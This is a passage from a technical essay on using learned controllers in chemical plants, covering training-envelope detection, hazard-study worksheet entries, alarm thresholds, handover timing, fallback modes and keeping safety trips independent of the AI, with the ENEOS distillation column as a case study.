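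Simulated runs need their own column in the coverage matrix, because adding them to the count of real events would be misleading. If 299 simulated startups pass without an upset, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an upset falls to 1%, but that bound applies only to the simulator. An error in the simulator's reaction rate would affect all 299 runs. Each simulated row should be tagged with the simulator version, the run number and the failure introduced. Engineers can then calculate the envelope with and without the simulated rows, and operators can see when a state counts as familiar only because of a simulation.

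The tags also let engineers find and replace simulated data after a plant change. When the invented plant changed its catalyst, simulated startups would have become out of date along with the real one, but the engineers could have rerun the simulations once a laboratory had measured the new catalyst's reaction rates.

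## Leaving the training envelope as a deviation, and the plant's response

Even with simulated data added, some regimes will stay outside the training envelope. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what takes over from the learned controller in those regimes, how fast the handover must happen and who is responsible for it. The plant's hazard study is a sensible place to record these decisions, because it already lists causes, consequences and safeguards for other deviations.

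### Two boundaries, four combinations

At any moment a plant is inside or outside its safe operating limits, and also inside or outside the training envelope.

| | Inside the training envelope | Outside the training envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Inside safe limits | Steady running on grade A. The learned controller runs. | Hour ten of a routine startup. No limit alarm sounds, but the learned controller should be off. |
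| Outside safe limits | A vessel that overfills every few weeks does so again. Alarms and trips respond, but an envelope detector does not. | Cooling water fails and the reactor overheats. Alarms, trips and the envelope detector all respond. |

A plant in a safe state that is unfamiliar to the network does not set off ordinary alarms. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* that operators' most common tool is a live alarm that sounds when a variable reaches a preset value. More alarms of this kind would not help, because each reading can be ordinary while the combination is new to the network.

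Nobody should treat the training envelope as a safety limit, because the training data can include unsafe states. Data from the startups at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, would have included an overfilled column, so a detector based on distance to the nearest records would have scored the next overfilled column as normal. The learned controller should run only where the plant is both inside the envelope and within its safe limits. Records from beyond a safe limit can still help to fit a plant model, but they should not widen the region in which the controller may act.

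The CCPS definition of a deviation does not cover a safe but unfamiliar state reached by following the procedure. The IEC definition can cover it, because that definition depends on the design intent, which the study team writes. If the design intent for the supervisory controller includes staying within the training envelope, then leaving the envelope is a deviation, and the team has to examine it like any other.

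Japanese guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, first published in November 2020, also connect the two kinds of review. *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary of their revision by the labour ministry (MHLW), lists as one of the changes a clearer account of how an AI assessment relates to HAZOP and other established risk reviews.

### A worksheet entry for a grade change

Suppose the invented reactor is changing from grade A to grade B, which runs hotter, and a learned controller is adjusting the set-points of the basic loops. The hydrogen has reached its new level and the controller is raising the temperature when one of the two cooling pumps stops. The temperature loop opens the cooling valve further, which keeps the reactor at its set-point. The historian has records of three pump outages, all during steady running.

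| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and step | Supervisory control of the reactor; grade change A to B, raising the temperature |
| Design intent | The learned controller raises the temperature set-point within the safe limits and the training envelope |
| Deviation | "Other than": the plant is outside the training envelope, with every reading inside its safe limits |
| Cause | One of two cooling pumps stops |
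| Consequence | The controller keeps raising the temperature as it would with two pumps. The cooling valve reaches fully open, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it, and the reactor may rupture |
| Detection | Distance to the nearest recorded grade changes, checked every minute |
| Safeguards | High-temperature trip that stops the feed, with its own sensor; relief valve |
| Response | The basic loops take over automatically and return to the grade A temperature. The operator pauses the grade change and checks the pumps |
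| Owner | Shift supervisor for the response; control engineer for the envelope and its thresholds |
| Recommendation | Connect the pump-running signals to the control system and the historian |

The team judges the consequence as if every safeguard had failed, then asks whether the safeguards are good enough. It lists the envelope detector under detection, not safeguards, because the detector uses the same transmitters as the controller, so a frozen transmitter can give both a false reading. An overview of the Japanese guidelines from FDMA, the country's fire and disaster agency, similarly distinguishes an "external safety mechanism", which monitors and corrects the AI's output, from a system that ensures safety independently of the AI's input, processing and output. The detector is an external safety mechanism, and the high-temperature trip is an independent system.

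Other causes of the same deviation need their own entries because the right response may differ. If a new batch of catalyst is more active than the old one, lowering the temperature is still sensible, but checking the pumps won't help. If the controller proposes a shortcut that moves hydrogen and temperature together, software can score the action and block it before it reaches the plant, so no handover is needed.

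### Startups and other planned departures

A planned startup needs no detector, because everyone knows about it days in advance. It needs a permissive, which is a condition that must hold before the control system lets something start. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, describes an interlock of this kind in its account of a field test, and says that it guards against wrong operations and procedural mistakes. In the invented plant, operators could switch the learned controller on only if:

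- the procedure is at a step that the coverage matrix lists as covered
- both cooling pumps are running
- engineers have approved the current catalyst batch and feed delivery
- every safety trip that the worksheet relies on is in service
- the envelope in use belongs to the current version of the network

For any AI that can act on a plant, *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) suggests also checking whether its data are fresh enough and whether the action is valid in the current operating mode.

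The control system should keep checking these conditions after the controller has started. If a pump then stops, the fallback control takes over at once, without a statistical test. This is why the worksheet recommends connecting the pump signals, which takes two wires and can make a detector almost unnecessary for this upset.

The marker for the procedure step is the weak point, because an operator who sets it by hand may forget to. Where possible, the control system should determine the step from valve positions and pump signals. The detector then serves as a second check.

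### Setting the thresholds

A detector has to find unannounced departures from the training envelope, and its designer has to choose how unusual a state must be to trigger a response. A common starting point is a threshold that 99% of normal rows stay within. A day has 1,440 minutes, so on one-minute data this threshold flags about 14 normal rows a day.

The usual remedy is persistence, where the detector responds only after several flagged readings in a row. If the flags were independent, five in a row would happen by chance about once in 19,000 years. But each minute's reading is nearly the same as the one before, so flagged readings come in runs. If the runs last ten minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any minute, there are 1.44 runs a day, and $0.9^4$, or 66%, of them last at least five minutes, so the detector still raises almost one false alarm a day on average.

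Two thresholds work better than one. The table assumes that runs are equally long at both thresholds, that the plant really leaves the envelope without warning twice a year, and that the detector flags both departures.

| | Warning | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary rows that pass | 99% | 99.99% |
| Normal rows flagged | 14 a day | 1 a week |
| False responses, after five readings in a row | 345 a year | 3.5 a year |
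| Share of responses that are genuine | 0.6% | 37% |
| Effect | A mark on the operator's display | The fallback takes over |

CISA advises plant owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. A warning that is correct once in 170 times should therefore not trigger an audible alarm.

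These figures apply to steady running, and the other regimes need their own thresholds. Grade changes fill so few rows that a single 99% threshold for all the data could flag every minute of them and still meet its target. There is also too little data to set a 99.99% threshold for grade changes, which would flag one row in 10,000. The 12 six-hour changes from A to B on the present catalyst fill only 4,320 rows.

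An engineer can instead score each recorded change against the others, and set the withdrawal threshold at the highest score that any of them sustained for five readings. If the next change is an ordinary one, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 13, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is about

$$\frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{13} \approx 8\%$$

With about 12 grade changes a year in both directions, this produces roughly one false withdrawal a year. For a startup with only two comparable examples, the same formula gives a false withdrawal rate of one in three, and with one example there is nothing to score it against. Changing the threshold can't make up for the missing startups, so the permissive has to keep the controller off.

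The rules for switching the learned controller back on matter as much as the thresholds. In the worksheet example, the basic loops cool the reactor, the plant returns to a familiar state and the detector's score falls. If the learned controller switched back on automatically, it would start raising the temperature again with the pump still stopped. A reasonable rule is to keep it off until the score has stayed below the warning threshold for an hour and someone has found the cause, and then to have an operator switch it on.

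Each change to the network also changes the envelope. Amblard and colleagues write that plants must revise their HAZOP every few years, but engineers may retrain a network every month. Engineers should therefore treat retraining as a plant change, recalculate the thresholds and check the worksheet entries that depend on them.

### The time the process allows

A withdrawal is useful only if it comes early enough. The condition is

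$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{persist}} + t_{\text{handover}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The four terms on the left are the time until the detector's score crosses the threshold and a reading shows it, the wait for further readings, the transfer of control, and the time the fallback needs to take effect. For the stopped pump, the engineers might get this timeline from a simulator:

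| Minute | With withdrawal | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pump stops | Pump stops |
| 4 | Score crosses the withdrawal threshold | The same |
| 9 | Fifth high reading; basic loops take over | Temperature set-point still rising |
| 14 | Less heat from the reaction; cooling valve starts to close | Cooling valve still opening |
| 20 | Stable | Cooling valve fully open |
| 31.5 | – | High-temperature alarm |
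| 35 | – | High-temperature trip |

The available time is 20 minutes, although the trip comes 15 minutes later. Once the cooling valve is fully open, the basic loops cannot add more cooling, and the operator has to cut the feed.

The last two rows assume that the temperature is 1 K above its target at minute 20 and that this excess grows by a factor of $e$ every five minutes. The excess reaches the 10 K alarm at minute 31.5 and the 20 K trip at minute 35. An operator who waited for the ordinary alarm would have 3.5 minutes to prevent a trip, compared with 26 minutes from the moment of withdrawal.

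Manual handover would be too slow here. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice the warning, understand it and take over, recovery comes at minute 24.

Slow sampling has the same effect. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a controller that acts every 180 seconds on a real factory energy system, an interval chosen partly to speed up the simulations. At that interval, collecting five readings in a row could take until minute 19, and recovery could take until minute 24. However, the detector can and probably should run more often than the controller.

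### Choosing the fallback

| Response | Suitable when | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last action | A sensor drops out briefly, and basic loops are still working underneath | The controller moves the valves itself and the reaction can run away |
| Return to the basic loops | The loops suit the present state and their valves have room to move | The reactor is cold, a valve is fully open, or no loop exists |
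| Manual operation | The process is slow and operators have practised recently | The process allows only minutes |
| Trip | A safe limit is close, or nothing else can act in time | The alarm is likely to be false |

Whether holding the last action is the most cautious choice depends on what the controller was adjusting. If it was adjusting set-points, the control loops keep responding to the plant. If it was moving the cooling valve directly, holding the valve still removes all feedback control from a reaction that speeds up as it warms. This is a good reason to keep learned controllers at the supervisory layer where possible.

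Returning to the basic loops also requires preparation. The loops must not keep the set-point that the learned controller was raising, so the worksheet specifies a temperature for them to return to. The reactor has passed through the combination of that temperature and the new hydrogen level in 30 grade changes. If the learned controller was moving valves, each loop's integrator must also have been tracking the actual valve position, or the valve will jump when the loop takes over.

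Tripping the plant at every withdrawal would be safe in the short term but harmful over the years, because a hazardous startup follows each shutdown. The invented plant would have 3.5 false withdrawals a year in steady running and about one a year during grade changes. These would add some 22 shutdowns and startups in five years, compared with two startups in the past five. The trip should still act on its own limits, but the envelope detector should not trigger it.

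### Controllers in working plants

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves there about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. Together with Yokogawa's own accounts, it gives the following sequence:

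1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and a reinforcement learning controller practised on it.
2. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense.
3. For six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The controller then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, the staff had planned responses to a malfunction, and operators could switch it off.

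In January and February 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption a year later, and Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. If such problems occur at a constant rate, four years without one puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

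All of this evidence concerns a column in production. The controller dealt with daily changes in the feed and outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. But Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that the team scheduled the test for the period before a maintenance shutdown, and that it ended when the shutdown began. None of the accounts mentions who ran the column while it was emptied and restarted. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff describe a model that works within 5% of the target level, a range better suited to keeping a column steady than to filling it.

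Yokogawa's claim that the controller is robust to plant changes is uncertain. The company announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. However, an account accompanying the interviews with plant staff describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if the new version was an optional improvement or if there were two shutdowns, but neither account shows whether this was the case.

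The ENEOS controller was trained in a simulator, so it is only indirect evidence about controllers trained on a plant's historian. A closer match is a temperature controller for a dividing-wall column, a distillation column with an internal partition that lets one vessel separate several products. In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues report that Park and colleagues trained this controller on historical operating data, much of it apparently from manual operation, and then adjusted it further during real use. The survey does not specify which regimes the controller ran in. Adjusting the controller during use also complicates the hazard study, because the controller the team reviewed is no longer quite the one in service.

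Two other systems had a limited scope. A controller for the acidity of an open-air algae reactor, also in the survey, began by copying a PID controller, and its designers updated it daily. In the factory energy system, the researchers controlled the test conditions, including the heat demand and whether the system was in production or building mode. They also restricted the controller to a fixed list of set-points, giving up some possible savings for stability. A fixed list makes the training envelope easier to check because engineers can count how often each set-point appears in the data.

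Bloor and colleagues also explain why a slow phase of human review is hard to avoid. In principle, an engineer could estimate a new policy's performance from old records by giving each recorded run the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_\beta(u_t \mid x_t)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the probabilities that the new and the old controller choose the recorded action. Most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. If the new one does too, and disagrees with the old one at a single step, $w$ is zero and the run contributes nothing. The records can therefore evaluate the new controller only where it behaves like the old one.

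### Handover at the worst moment

When the plant behaves strangely, the detector withdraws the learned controller, and operators who have had little to do for a long time must take over a process they may not understand. Critics of automation reasonably object to this, and the experience at ENEOS supports part of their objection. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff recall this as early nervousness, but phoning for permission loses time, so a worksheet should state that anyone on shift may stop the controller without asking.

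CISA warns that personnel who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At ENEOS, one adjustment every 15 minutes came to about 35,000 a year, so in four years the controller has taken away about 140,000 chances to practice. Durkin and colleagues point out that the experts in startups and grade changes were already retiring.

The objection is weaker for planned departures, which make up most of the time outside the envelope. Operators run a startup from the first step, so there is no handover midway. The objection is also weaker where basic loops can take over by themselves. In the pump example, the loops act at minute 9, and the operator has the rest of the shift to find the fault. Conventional automation has the same problem. Yokogawa notes that experienced operators often have to halt automatic control when, for example, rain suddenly cools the equipment.

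The objection is strongest at plants like ENEOS's, where the learned controller replaced manual work because conventional control could not do the job. Staff there say they can stop the AI and go back to normal operation, but for these two valves normal operation meant adjustment by hand. Such a plant could prepare a simpler, less efficient operating mode that needs fewer adjustments, perhaps using more steam and less waste heat. It could also switch the controller off for one shift a month. An eight-hour shift would give the crew about 32 rounds of practice and add new manual records to the historian.

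### Keeping protection outside the controller

In its section on fail-safe mechanisms, CISA's December 2025 guidance asks owners to ensure that AI systems can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". It says that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that owners should add these to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Elsewhere, the guidance calls for mechanisms that return each AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the return. It also recommends logging the AI's actions under their own identity, which would help engineers separate them from operators' actions in later training data.

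The guidance supports including departure from the training envelope in the hazard study, but it gives no values for thresholds, persistence or handover times. Guidance for every kind of infrastructure could hardly do so, because these values depend on the plant. The 20 minutes in the example, for instance, depend on one reactor's cooling system.

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues for stricter independence between AI and safety systems. In Koelemij's view, AI changes how a process can reach its safe operating limits, but not the limits themselves. A runaway reaction has the same effects whether an operator, a software fault or an AI decision started it. Process safety is based on the assumption that any controller will eventually be wrong, so protection has to work even then. An AI system may optimise, advise and coordinate, but it should have no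 means of changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing safeguards.

The argument about limits is sound, and it justifies drawing two boundaries instead of one. It also applies when an attacker feeds the controller false but ordinary-looking readings. An envelope detector will not flag them, but a trip with its own sensor still measures the real temperature.

Even with fixed limits, risk rises if the trips have to act more often. Suppose the high-temperature trip fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If it has to act once in ten years, an unprotected runaway happens about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the reactor closer to the limit and the trip has to act every year, a runaway happens about once in 100 years, with the same trip and setting. A plant that installs a learned controller should count how often its trips act and compare that with the rate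 assumed in the hazard study.

The bigger difficulty is that operators bypass some trips during startup, when the training data are thinnest. Koelemij's rule stops the AI from disabling a safeguard, but a person can still switch off a trip, even one that is entirely independent of the controller. The permissive for the invented plant therefore includes the state of the trips. If someone bypasses a trip that the worksheet relies on, the learned controller hands over to the fallback and stays off until that trip is back in service.

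This rule has little effect on a controller meant only for steady running and grade changes, but it significantly restricts one meant for startups, such as the controller that Durkin and colleagues tested in simulation. Their simulated startups begin with the reactor full and warm, and a plant may have restored many of its trips by that stage. A startup controller could be allowed to take over then, after operators have handled the purging, filling and heating.
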